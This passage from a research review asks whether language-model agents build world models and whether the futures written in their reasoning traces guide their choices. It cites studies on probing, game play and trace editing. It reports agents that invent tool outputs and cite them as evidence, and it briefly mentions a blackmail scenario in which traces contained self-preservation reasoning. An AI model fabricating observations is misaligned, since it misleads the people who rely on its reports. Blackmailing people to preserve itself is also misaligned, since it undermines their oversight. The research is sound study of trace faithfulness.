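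To test whether the model used its map, the researchers changed the taxi's position in the model's activations. In each trial the taxi stood one move from its goal, and they edited the activations to encode the taxi at a different intersection next to the same goal. The model then chose the move that would reach the goal from the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that move without an edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when the edit encoded a random intersection.

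The model's mistakes came mostly from losing track of its current intersection. On long routes far from the goal, the signal for that intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of fully legal routes from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the consistency test from 0.52 to 0.69. Some failures remained, but the gains show that a model with a good internal map can still produce an incoherent set of outputs.

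However, Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 13% of intersections to the same standard in the model trained on shortest paths that Vafa and colleagues had found so good at planning routes. The model did represent the direction of the goal, and its moves followed that representation. An agent can evidently behave skilfully in familiar conditions with much less than a map of its environment.

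In physics, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately. But when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the work of Kepler, who fitted the shapes of orbits but did not explain them as Newton did.

### The argument that capable agents must have world models

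Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The proof shows how to estimate P from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with some unknown probability. Someone offers the robot a choice between two goals: at most three of its next ten pushes succeed, or more than three do. Each option begins with a different action, so the robot's first action reveals which one it is pursuing. A competent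 robot picks the likelier option, and repeating the offer with other thresholds narrows down the probability. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a push works half the time and the robot always matches the best possible agent (δ = 0), goals of 51 steps are enough to estimate the push's probability of success to within 0.1. Longer goals or fewer failures make the estimate more accurate. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

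The theorem does not settle whether a language-model agent has a world model. It assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and that every state can be reached from every other. The second assumption fails on a computer where a deleted file may be unrecoverable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments and less general agents. The result still requires competence, and a single successful repair does not show that an agent can handle a whole family of long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next step without its choices revealing anything about P, so such an agent needs no world model.

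The theorem also concerns information in the agent's policy, meaning the whole pattern of its choices. The paper states that the theorem proves a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could satisfy the theorem without predicting anything in its trace, or without writing a trace at all.

### Beliefs about an opponent

The models in the taxi and Othello experiments wrote no reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies a model that does. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The opponent followed one of five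 fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, play at random, copy the model's last move (tit for tat), or cooperate until the model first defects and defect from then on. The prompt gave the payoffs and the last ten rounds but did not name the opponent's strategy, which is the fact that matters most.

The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, asked the model a multiple-choice question about which strategy it was facing or what it would do next, and recorded the probability of each answer. When the opponent always cooperated, the model identified that strategy 2% of the time before any reasoning and 88% of the time after the full trace. Its answer about this opponent's strategy typically settled 40% of the way through the trace, while its choice of move settled very near the end. Changes in its answer about the strategy tended to come before changes in its choice of move.

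Against tit for tat, reasoning made the model's play worse. Its identification of the opponent barely improved, from 49% to 51%, while the average probability it gave to the best move fell from 71% to 35%. The researchers blame premature commitment, in which the model settles on a wrong hypothesis and rarely reconsiders it. But in 95% of the rounds that ended with a wrong answer about this opponent, the model had held the right answer earlier in the same trace and abandoned it. Its answer also typically kept changing until 88% of the way through the trace. Within a round, the problem looks more like abandoning a correct answer than deciding too soon.

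Commitment is easier to see across rounds, and the game itself may cause it. A model that mistakes a tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects will defect, and the opponent will defect in return. After ten rounds, the history in the prompt fits both strategies equally well, so the model has no evidence to correct its mistake.

These answers measure what the model would say if it stopped to answer a question, which may differ from what its activations represent. The study therefore also used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to produce. In one game against tit for tat, "exploit" ranked among the top candidates 605 tokens before the word appeared in the trace. Across all the games, the lens also found words about risk and giving up, most of which did not appear in the text of the same round. The study did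 not remove these concepts from the activations, so nobody knows whether they affected the move.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, also looked for a hidden fact in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the grid world. The model had to find which of four buttons lit up red more often than the others. In an example game, the evidence first favoured button C and then A. With high reasoning effort, the activations moved from the region associated with choosing C to the one for A a few rounds after the evidence changed. With low effort, they stayed near C. This suggests that reasoning can help a model update what it represents, but the evidence is correlational and comes from a single game.

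### A representation the trace may not report

A representation can guide behaviour without appearing in the reasoning. The taxi model uses its map to navigate without writing about it. In the grid world, the researchers compared the decoded map with the agent's moves, but not with any description of the grid in its trace. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games, the words about risk appeared in the activations but mostly not in the text. Finding a world model in an agent's activations is therefore no evidence that its trace reports that model's predictions.

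## How accurate the predictions written in traces are

If an agent uses its trace to simulate actions before taking them, the outcomes it writes down should usually match what the environment would do. Models predict well in some environments and badly in others, and longer reasoning does not reliably improve their predictions.

### Three worlds with known answers

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a dozen language models on questions about three kinds of environment. In the grid world, an agent moves through rooms that contain keys, doors, fire and flowing water. The chess world uses positions from real puzzles, followed by 14 random legal moves so that models can't rely on games they remember. The terminal world uses records of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, attempting 110 software tasks. Liu and colleagues chose a weak agent because its sessions are long and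 full of mistakes, which makes them harder to follow.

The questions fall into five types. Perceptual questions concern the current observation, such as whether a red ball is visible. Memory questions depend on earlier observations. Causal questions concern the effects of actions, including actions nobody has taken. Uncertainty questions test whether a model reports that it has too little evidence. Compound questions require evidence from several rooms, files or moments.

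In the grid world, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of the perceptual questions wrong and 25.3% of the causal ones. Its error rate on each of the other three types was 6% or lower. On one causal level, water advances by one row per step, and the model has to predict which cells will still be passable later. OpenAI's o3 got 43.3% of the questions on this level wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors.

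The gap between 0.4% and 25.3% also reflects differences other than the need to simulate. All the causal levels use a format that combines a list of objects, a drawing of the grid and earlier observations. GPT-5.5's error rate in that format was 21.3%, compared with 1.1% for lists alone and 3.1% for drawings alone. The format may be harder to read, or its error rate may be high because the causal questions use it. Written notices inside the levels also increase errors. On one level, Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of questions wrong without a notice and 42.0% wrong when an accurate notice explained the rules. The events to simulate were the same, so the extra errors must have come from how the model handled the notice.

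Liu and colleagues scored the models' final answers, which may differ from the predictions in their traces. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games, for example, DeepSeek's model often reached the right hypothesis about its opponent and then abandoned it.

### What longer reasoning changes

The effect of extended thinking on causal questions varied widely among the three worlds. The table gives error rates with thinking off and set to medium.

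| Model | Grid, off | Grid, on | Chess, off | Chess, on | Terminal, off | Terminal, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.5% | 25.3% | 43.0% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% | 49.0% | 44.0% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% | 25.2% | 50.0% | 48.0% | – | 10.4% |

In the grid world, thinking made both Claude models worse, and Sonnet's error rate reached 27.1% at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states instead of relying on its observations.

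Their results for individual levels do not fit this explanation well. Six of the nine causal levels belong to the benchmark's hard subset. Thinking slightly lowered the average error rate on those six, from 30% to 28% for Sonnet and from 31% to 29% for Opus. On one of them, a flood puts out a fire and briefly opens a way through, while a notice gives false timings. Thinking cut Sonnet's error rate there from 56.1% to 38.5%, and Opus's from 46.7% to 39.6%. The overall rise therefore seems to come mainly from the three easier levels. If invented intermediate states were the cause, error rates should have risen at least as much on the hard levels.

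Chess is the clearest exception. The causal questions ask whether a move would leave a side in check, or how many pieces would lose all their defenders after one or two moves. GPT-5.5 got 43% of them wrong without thinking and 1% with thinking. The Claude models barely improved, so familiarity with the rules of chess can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5's accuracy also depended on how the starting position was described. When the researchers added a text code that had two pieces swapped, its error rate on causal questions rose from 1% to 9%, even though the correct board was still in the prompt.

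Thinking also mostly helped in the terminal world, where Sonnet's causal error rate fell to 4.7% at the highest thinking setting. But GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and their reference answers from the session records, which can't confirm what would have happened after a command that nobody ran. For example, one question asks whether a fatal compiler error would have disappeared if an earlier command had deleted a line from a different file. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with GPT-5.4, which could favour a related model such as GPT-5.5.

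In the terminal world, GPT-5.5 did much worse on questions where the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. It got 23.1% of them wrong with medium thinking and 19.2% wrong with no thinking. Recognizing insufficient evidence may matter more than skill at simulation when an agent is deciding whether to run a command, because an agent that doesn't notice that evidence is missing has no reason to look for it.

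OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the absolute error rates are probably out of date.

### Predicting the next observation

A more direct test is to give a model the real history and one action, then compare its prediction with what the environment returned. A correct prediction may be worded differently from the real output, so *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a judge model to match predicted states instead of requiring identical text. *CoMAP* (2026) scores the changes an action caused. This matters because a click may alter only a few items on a web page, and a model could do well by copying the rest.

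Models trained specifically to make such predictions can be very accurate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models predict about 99% of single steps correctly in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and in ScienceWorld, a text game of science tasks. Their training data included tens of thousands of recorded sessions per environment. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,200 steps from each game. A judge model accepted 46% of its predictions in ALFWorld and 37% in ScienceWorld. The two papers scored predictions differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an ordinary agent's predictions can be much worse than a trained simulator's.

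Some observations are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to simulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* separates environments such as terminals, whose internal state changes with each action, from search tools, where prediction depends on factual knowledge. An agent usually searches for something because it lacks that knowledge, so even an excellent simulator of the search engine couldn't replace the search. User replies are hard to predict because several may be equally plausible. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a trained model considers several possible replies in its trace before predicting one. The user may reply differently even if the model's view of the situation was accurate.

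### Errors over many steps

Even a low error rate per step adds up when a trace simulates a long sequence. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are correct is pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, a ten-step simulation is fully correct about 60% of the time. At 99%, the chance is about 90% for ten steps and falls to 60% at about 51 steps.

Errors are rarely independent, so the share of fully correct simulations can be higher or lower than this. Suppose a model is always right on half of its tasks but only 90% accurate per step on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but 67% of its ten-step simulations are fully correct because the mistakes are concentrated in the hard tasks. Now suppose that accuracy starts at 99% and drops by one percentage point with each step. Only 57% of ten-step simulations are then fully correct, although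 someone who measured only the first step would expect 90%.

Mistakes also aren't independent when one leads to another. This makes failed simulations worse but doesn't change how many are fully correct, since a single mistake is enough to fail. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), two annotators noticed that once a simulated tool returned an error, the simulator tended to produce more tool errors on later turns.

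A model may also avoid step-by-step simulation. On one HalluWorld level, a river carries objects at a fixed speed, and the model must use an old notice to work out where they are now. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 10.0% after six steps to 22.9% after nine, as expected if errors compound. But over the same increase, Sonnet's error rate with thinking fell from 17.7% to 1.5%. Multiplying the speed by the number of steps gives the position in one calculation, so a longer interval need not be harder.

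For many decisions, a simulation doesn't need to be correct in every detail. The agent that repaired the rounding function only needed to know whether the test would pass. An agent that acts also receives new observations, which it can use to correct mistaken predictions. When Liu and colleagues had models answer questions while moving through the grid world turn by turn, GPT-5.5's error rate was 27.4%, compared with 40.7% when it saw the same states without navigation. Four other models also improved significantly, and none became significantly worse. Another model had chosen the route, so the improvement did not come from choosing informative actions.

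One-step tests miss these effects because they supply the real history at each step. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tests newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol on single steps, and also includes a longer test using ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. An agent attempts each task once in the real environment and once in a simulation, where a language model writes every observation. The simulator therefore has to build on its own earlier output, as a model does in a trace.

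### Tool results that no tool returned

Sometimes a model predicts a tool's output in its trace and then treats the prediction as the actual output. The agent then has no reason to call the tool.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) found this failure in agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. The agents received alerts and could use tools to look up how the system's components were connected. In a typical case, an agent writes that it can't call the tools, assumes that a log shows a refused connection, and later cites that log as evidence. GPT-5 checked 3,073 traces for this and 15 other failures. When a trace contained invented tool results, the agent was less than a third as likely to give a valid path for how the fault could have spread.

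The link with the diagnosis itself was less consistent. Traces with invented results were about 1.5 times as likely as other traces to contain a correct answer among agents that alternated between reasoning and acting, but less than a quarter as likely among agents that made a full plan first. Riddell and colleagues point out that 69% of the planning agents' traces with invented results also contained execution errors, compared with 7% for the alternating agents. Those errors could explain much of the difference. The alerts alone may also have contained enough information for a correct diagnosis.

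For example, the small model Qwen3-4B could often identify the fault from the alerts, even though it had a poor account of how faults spread. When alternating between reasoning and acting, it used its tools to explore the system in only 23% of runs, compared with an average of about 95% for the other models. On one set of faults, 2% of its runs included a valid path, but 29% included the correct component and fault type among three guesses, not far below the 35% for the much larger Qwen3-32B.

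Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured in *The Reasoning Trap* how often models invent or misuse tools when they can't do what the user asks. They wrote requests for 296 tools, such as one for the current time in a particular village, then withheld the necessary tool and gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool. The right response was to say that it couldn't help. A judge model flagged responses in which the model invented a tool or its output, or used the irrelevant tool.

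| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |

Both kinds of training used the same data and rewards, so Yin and colleagues attribute the large increase to the reasoning step. But the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model that didn't. It may have invented more tools because it had learned more thoroughly that every request needs a tool. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the rates, which suggests that practice with tools is not the only cause.

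Turning on thinking in a model that already supports it had a smaller effect. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more cases out of 296. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tools and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool.

These rates include misused tools as well as invented results, so they overstate how often models invent observations. The invented results are also poor evidence of simulation, because a trace may read like a simulation even when the model lacks the information to run one. For example, a model without a clock has no information from which to predict the current time, so it can only write something that looks like a clock's output.

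### Agents trained to write predictions

Some researchers deliberately train agents to simulate. In *Dyna-Think*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) started with traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while operating a computer. They used GPT-4o to cut each trace down to the reasoning, the chosen action and any simulation related to that action, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the shortened traces. In an early experiment, training on long traces with unrelated simulations had made agents perform worse.

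They next used real results to improve the agent's predictions, and compared three training targets. In next-state prediction, the agent learns to write the whole next observation, while in state-change prediction it writes only the relevant changes. For the third target, GPT-4o compares the agent's written simulation with what happened and writes a critique, which the agent learns to produce. If the agent plans to copy a file into a folder, for example, the critique might be that it should first make sure the folder exists.

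Yu and colleagues found that critiques improved the agent's actions. With three attempts per task, their model performed about as well as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 while writing half as many tokens. They also report that agents with stronger world models solved more tasks. This correlation is expected under the simulation reading, but the same training could have improved both the predictions and the actions without one depending on the other.

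*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SR²AM, a system trained to simulate only when needed. On each turn, the model decides whether to make a new plan, continue with an old one or act directly. A plan describes the present state, proposes actions and predicts the states that would follow. The 30-billion-parameter version averaged 71.3% on eleven benchmarks of mathematics, science, data analysis and web search, close to the 73.2% of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. It used 26% to 95% fewer reasoning tokens than strong agents of similar size. Reinforcement learning made its plans 22.8% longer on average, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only two percentage points.

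The written predictions seem to account for little of this. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 66.6% on a sample of the benchmark questions. A version whose training data had unstructured text in place of the predicted states and actions scored 65.2%. With 990 runs per version, a difference this small could be due to chance. Removing the free-form reasoning instead lowered the score to 46.8%. The unstructured text may still have contained some predictions, so the comparison tests the format of the predictions more than their content.

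The training data are also a problem, because another model created the plans by annotating finished trajectories, with access to what happened after each step. The "predicted" states in the training examples are therefore closer to narration than to forecasts. A model trained on them might still learn to predict well, but Deng and colleagues leave comparing its predictions with real outcomes to future work.

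### Better predictions and better actions

Che and colleagues tested whether learning to predict an environment makes an agent better at acting in it. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and then predict the next observation. One version got a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the real next observation. Another was rewarded for matching an observation from an unrelated step, and a third received random rewards. The table shows the results in ALFWorld when the prompt listed the available actions.

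| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 | Failed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| Real observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Unrelated observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

The agent that learned from unrelated observations predicted less accurately than the untrained agent but solved three times as many tasks in one attempt. Correct targets helped a little, since the agent trained on them did best on single attempts. But most of the improvement came from all three trained agents issuing far fewer commands that failed and spending less time repeating the same actions. When the prompt didn't list the available actions, the agent with the most accurate predictions solved 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, while the other two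 trained agents solved over 14%.

These results come from one small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of accurate predictions. They also concern what the agent learned from training, not whether it used a particular prediction in a particular trace. Even so, they undermine the inference from correlations like the one in Dyna-Think, because an agent's actions can improve while its predictions get worse.

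In one of Che and colleagues' examples, an agent has to heat an apple and is at an open microwave containing an egg. It reasons that the microwave won't work because there is no apple inside, although it is holding the apple. It considers the stove, then tries the microwave anyway "just in case", and succeeds. The agent would score poorly as a simulator if judged on this prediction, even though it acted competently.

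Inaccurate predictions are evidence that a trace is a poor simulation or not a simulation at all, but an agent may write accurate predictions without using them. To find out whether it used them, researchers need to examine how its choices relate to the futures described in its trace, as a study of the game four-in-a-row does.

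## Whether the chosen move depends on the futures written out

Board games are a convenient test of whether a model acts on the futures in its trace, because the trace names possible moves and the model then has to play one. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably rarer in training data than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory. Chen and colleagues found that the models' moves depended on their traces, but hardly at all on the lookahead in them.

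### Search trees from 9,696 traces

Each pair of the 27 models played four games. Full traces were available for 14 of the models, for a total of 9,696 traces from 1,092 games. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. Depth 1 holds the moves the model considered playing next, depth 2 the opponent's possible replies, depth 3 the model's answers to those replies, and so on. GPT-5 was told to include only moves that the model explicitly considered in the trace.

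To check the trees, an annotator transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the annotator's exactly in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed only slightly. GPT-5 recovered 97% of the moves at depth 1 and 84% at depth 4. The extra errors at greater depth could make deep moves look somewhat less useful than they were.

The trees were wide and shallow. In the hand-transcribed set, the average trace contained 5.7 candidate moves, 1.3 opponent replies and 1.2 moves further ahead. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models. Earlier research estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but those estimates came from the moves people played, whereas the models' depth comes from what they wrote. A model could also look ahead in its activations without writing anything down.

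Models with larger trees tended to win more games. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. The number of candidate moves predicted a model's win rate (p = 0.0025), and depth did not significantly improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for that number (p = 0.82). With only 14 models, the depth result is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter.

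### Four rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues next compared rules to find which best predicts a model's move from its tree. Each rule uses a score h(s) for a board position s. The score rises with the model's central pieces and its unblocked twos, threes and fours in a line, and falls with the opponent's. The researchers fitted the weight of each feature to the model's own choices.

The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores the position after every legal move. The myopic rule scores only the candidates in the trace, and ignores everything the model wrote about what would happen next:

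V(s) = h(s)

The full-tree rule, known as minimax, applies h(s) only at the end of each branch. It then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best available move:

V(s) = min V(s′) if the opponent moves next

V(s) = max V(s′) if the model moves next

Here s′ stands for each position that the trace considers after s. The discounted rule mixes the two approaches, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 for what comes later:

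V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′) if the opponent moves next

It uses the maximum when the model moves next. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting it to 1 gives minimax.

In an invented example, a model considers moves A and B and writes out two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the model.

| Candidate | Score right after the move | Score after the first reply | Score after the second reply |
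|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The myopic rule picks A, because 5 is more than 3. Minimax assumes the opponent will choose the reply worst for the model, so it values A at −4 and B at 2, and picks B. Under the discounted rule, A is worth 5 − 9γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so B is the better move when γ exceeds 0.25.

Under each rule, a move's probability is proportional to e raised to its value. The myopic rule gives A an 88% chance, while minimax gives it about 0.2%. If the model plays A, that is strong evidence for the myopic rule on this turn.

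### Which rule fits the models' moves

For all thirteen models that produced enough usable trees for this comparison, the myopic rule predicted moves better than minimax did. The myopic rule alone was right on 1,236 turns, and minimax alone on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier research on people, by contrast, tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule did.

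The rules that used the tree also beat the no-tree rule, so the list of candidates in a trace helps predict the move. It helped most for models that considered few candidates.

Chen and colleagues checked that their method could tell the rules apart by simulating players that followed either minimax or the myopic rule. The method identified both correctly for 12 of the 13 models, and the exception had the smallest sample. They also replaced the scoring features, which came from research on human players, with a more general set. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than minimax did, but γ was no longer zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call these values small, but 0.44 would change the choice from A to B in the invented example.

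A myopic player in this sense still takes some account of the future, because the score right after a move includes the opponent's unblocked threats. A player can see the danger of three enemy pieces next to an open cell without writing out the reply. The myopic rule leaves out only what the written replies add. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

Minimax may also be at a disadvantage because the trees are uneven. The average trace has 5.7 candidates and 1.3 replies, so most candidates have no written reply. Suppose a model writes replies mainly for the move it rates highest, to check that the move is safe. Minimax then lowers that move's value to account for the opponent's best reply but leaves the other candidates' scores unchanged, so it could predict the wrong move even if the model used its lookahead sensibly. The tests with simulated players don't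 rule this out, because those players followed one of the two rules exactly.

### Cutting branches out of the trace

The fitted rules show only correlations, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead it looked. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave each model the rest of its trace as its finished reasoning, and had it choose a move immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, which on its own changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

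The table shows how often the move changed after larger deletions, with one figure for each model.

| Edit | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch deleted | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| First-move paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Opponent-reply paragraphs also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

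Without the paragraphs about the chosen move, the models often chose a different one, which is evidence against the view that the trace only describes a choice already made. But they still played the same move in 40% to 68% of turns. They still had the board and the opening paragraphs of the trace, which often list threats, and that may have been enough when the right move was obvious.

Restoring the paragraphs that mentioned only the model's own next move almost eliminated the effect. Also restoring those that mentioned only the opponent's replies lowered the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The models then nearly always played their original moves, even though the paragraphs that mixed different depths or looked further ahead were still missing. Removing the deep lookahead, which most resembles a simulation, therefore had the least effect.

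### What a shallow paragraph may contain

A shallow paragraph may summarise deeper ones. Suppose a model spends four paragraphs working through the replies to move A, then concludes that A is safe. Because the conclusion names only A, the researchers would restore it with the other first-move paragraphs, and the model could then play A based on a conclusion it had reached by looking ahead. The experiment shows that models rarely need to reread their lookahead when they choose a move, but the lookahead may still have shaped what they wrote next.

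Chen and colleagues also discarded any edit that would have removed more than 85% of a trace. This excluded traces that dealt almost entirely with the chosen move, and deep lookahead may have mattered more in those. Labelling errors are a smaller concern. In 150 paragraphs that the researchers checked by hand, Opus 4.7 found 98.2% of the moves under consideration and labelled 97.2% of those with the right depth.

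A trace with missing paragraphs is also an unusual input, and the gap itself may make a model behave oddly. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open-weight models could tell that someone had edited their traces on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. Even when warned of possible edits, the models did only slightly better than chance, and they often missed the deletion of the second half of a trace. But a gap may affect a model that can't report it. Chen and colleagues' control is more reassuring, because deleting a large branch about a rejected move also left a gap but hardly ever changed the choice.

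### Resampling sentences

Researchers can test whether one part of a trace shapes later parts by deleting it and having the model write the rest again. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this method with forcing an immediate answer, using 20 traces that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for ten mathematics problems.

In the forced-answer test, the trace was stopped before and after each sentence, and the model had to answer 100 times at each point. Sentences that carried out calculations changed the answers most.

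In the resampling test, they went back to the point just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, then compared their final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is its replacement, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning. A and A′ are the final answers with and without the original sentence. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the two distributions differ more.

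By this measure, the sentences that mattered most set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step. Calculations mattered less. A calculation may be essential to the answer and still score low, because a model that has already chosen its method will usually write it again if someone removes it once.

The four-in-a-row experiment is closer to the forced-answer test, since the models had to move immediately. It can detect the effect of a paragraph that states a conclusion but may miss the effect of an earlier paragraph that led to that conclusion. Resampling the game traces would show whether changing a prediction about the opponent changes the model's conclusion about its own move.

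In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues removed ideas from traces by resampling until they stopped returning. Removing sentences that formed a plan clearly affected the model's decision, while removing sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. The self-preservation ideas usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling. Written plans can therefore influence what a model does, but a plan need not include a prediction of its results.

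### Other games and tasks

Chen and colleagues studied only one game, but other experiments also show that the text of a trace can affect a choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid where it needed a key to open a door. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the trace from another, then made the model choose a move. On average, the model gave the move that matched the inserted trace a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made for that prompt 13% to 17%.

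They also added one sentence stating that the model's second-favourite move was correct. When the model had given the move it eventually made less than a 70% probability, the added sentence always changed its preferred move. When that probability was above 95%, the sentence changed the preference 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases. These effects are much larger than those Macar and colleagues found for inserted sentences, perhaps because Okcu's model had to choose immediately and could not overrule the new sentence.

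In the grid, the model did not always act on its accurate predictions. In three examples, it correctly reported, when queried separately, that its chosen direction was blocked, but it moved into the wall anyway.

The content of a trace also matters on exam questions. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested five open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. A model's full trace raised its accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points compared with no trace. A trace of the same length from another question changed accuracy by −18 to +3 points, so extra text alone can't explain the improvement. The comparison doesn't separate lookahead from other useful content, such as recalled facts.

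Chess explanations seem to contain less information about the move than a reader might expect. For *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini explain its moves in endgame puzzles, then asked other models to identify each move from the explanation. On 50 of the puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B identified 4.7% of the moves from the board alone and 7.3% when also given the explanation with the move names hidden. With the names visible, it identified 68%. However, Llama often failed to name any move when the names were hidden, so a better chess player might have identified more moves from the same text.

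A model can also learn to choose good moves without searching, so good moves alone don't show that it looked ahead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe, using minimax to determine the best moves. In positions with at least five legal moves, the best model chose an optimal one 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random play. But when the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. A search would value both boards equally, though it might break ties between equally good moves differently. The models' activations also separated boards much more clearly by the stage of the game than by strategic features, such as whether a player had to block.

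Training can use lookahead more directly. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a neural network that already played chess well. The combined model analysed the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, and the researchers merged these analyses into an explanation of the original position. They then trained the model to write that explanation directly. After seven rounds, its estimated chess rating rose from 1782 to 2697, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071.

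This procedure passes information from later positions back to the current choice, which the myopic rule does not do. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, also checked candidate moves, so the model's own lookahead may not account for the whole improvement. The higher rating also doesn't show that the finished model relies on the future moves it writes. It may have learned to evaluate positions well enough to choose moves without writing out what follows.

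### Whether ignoring distant predictions is sensible

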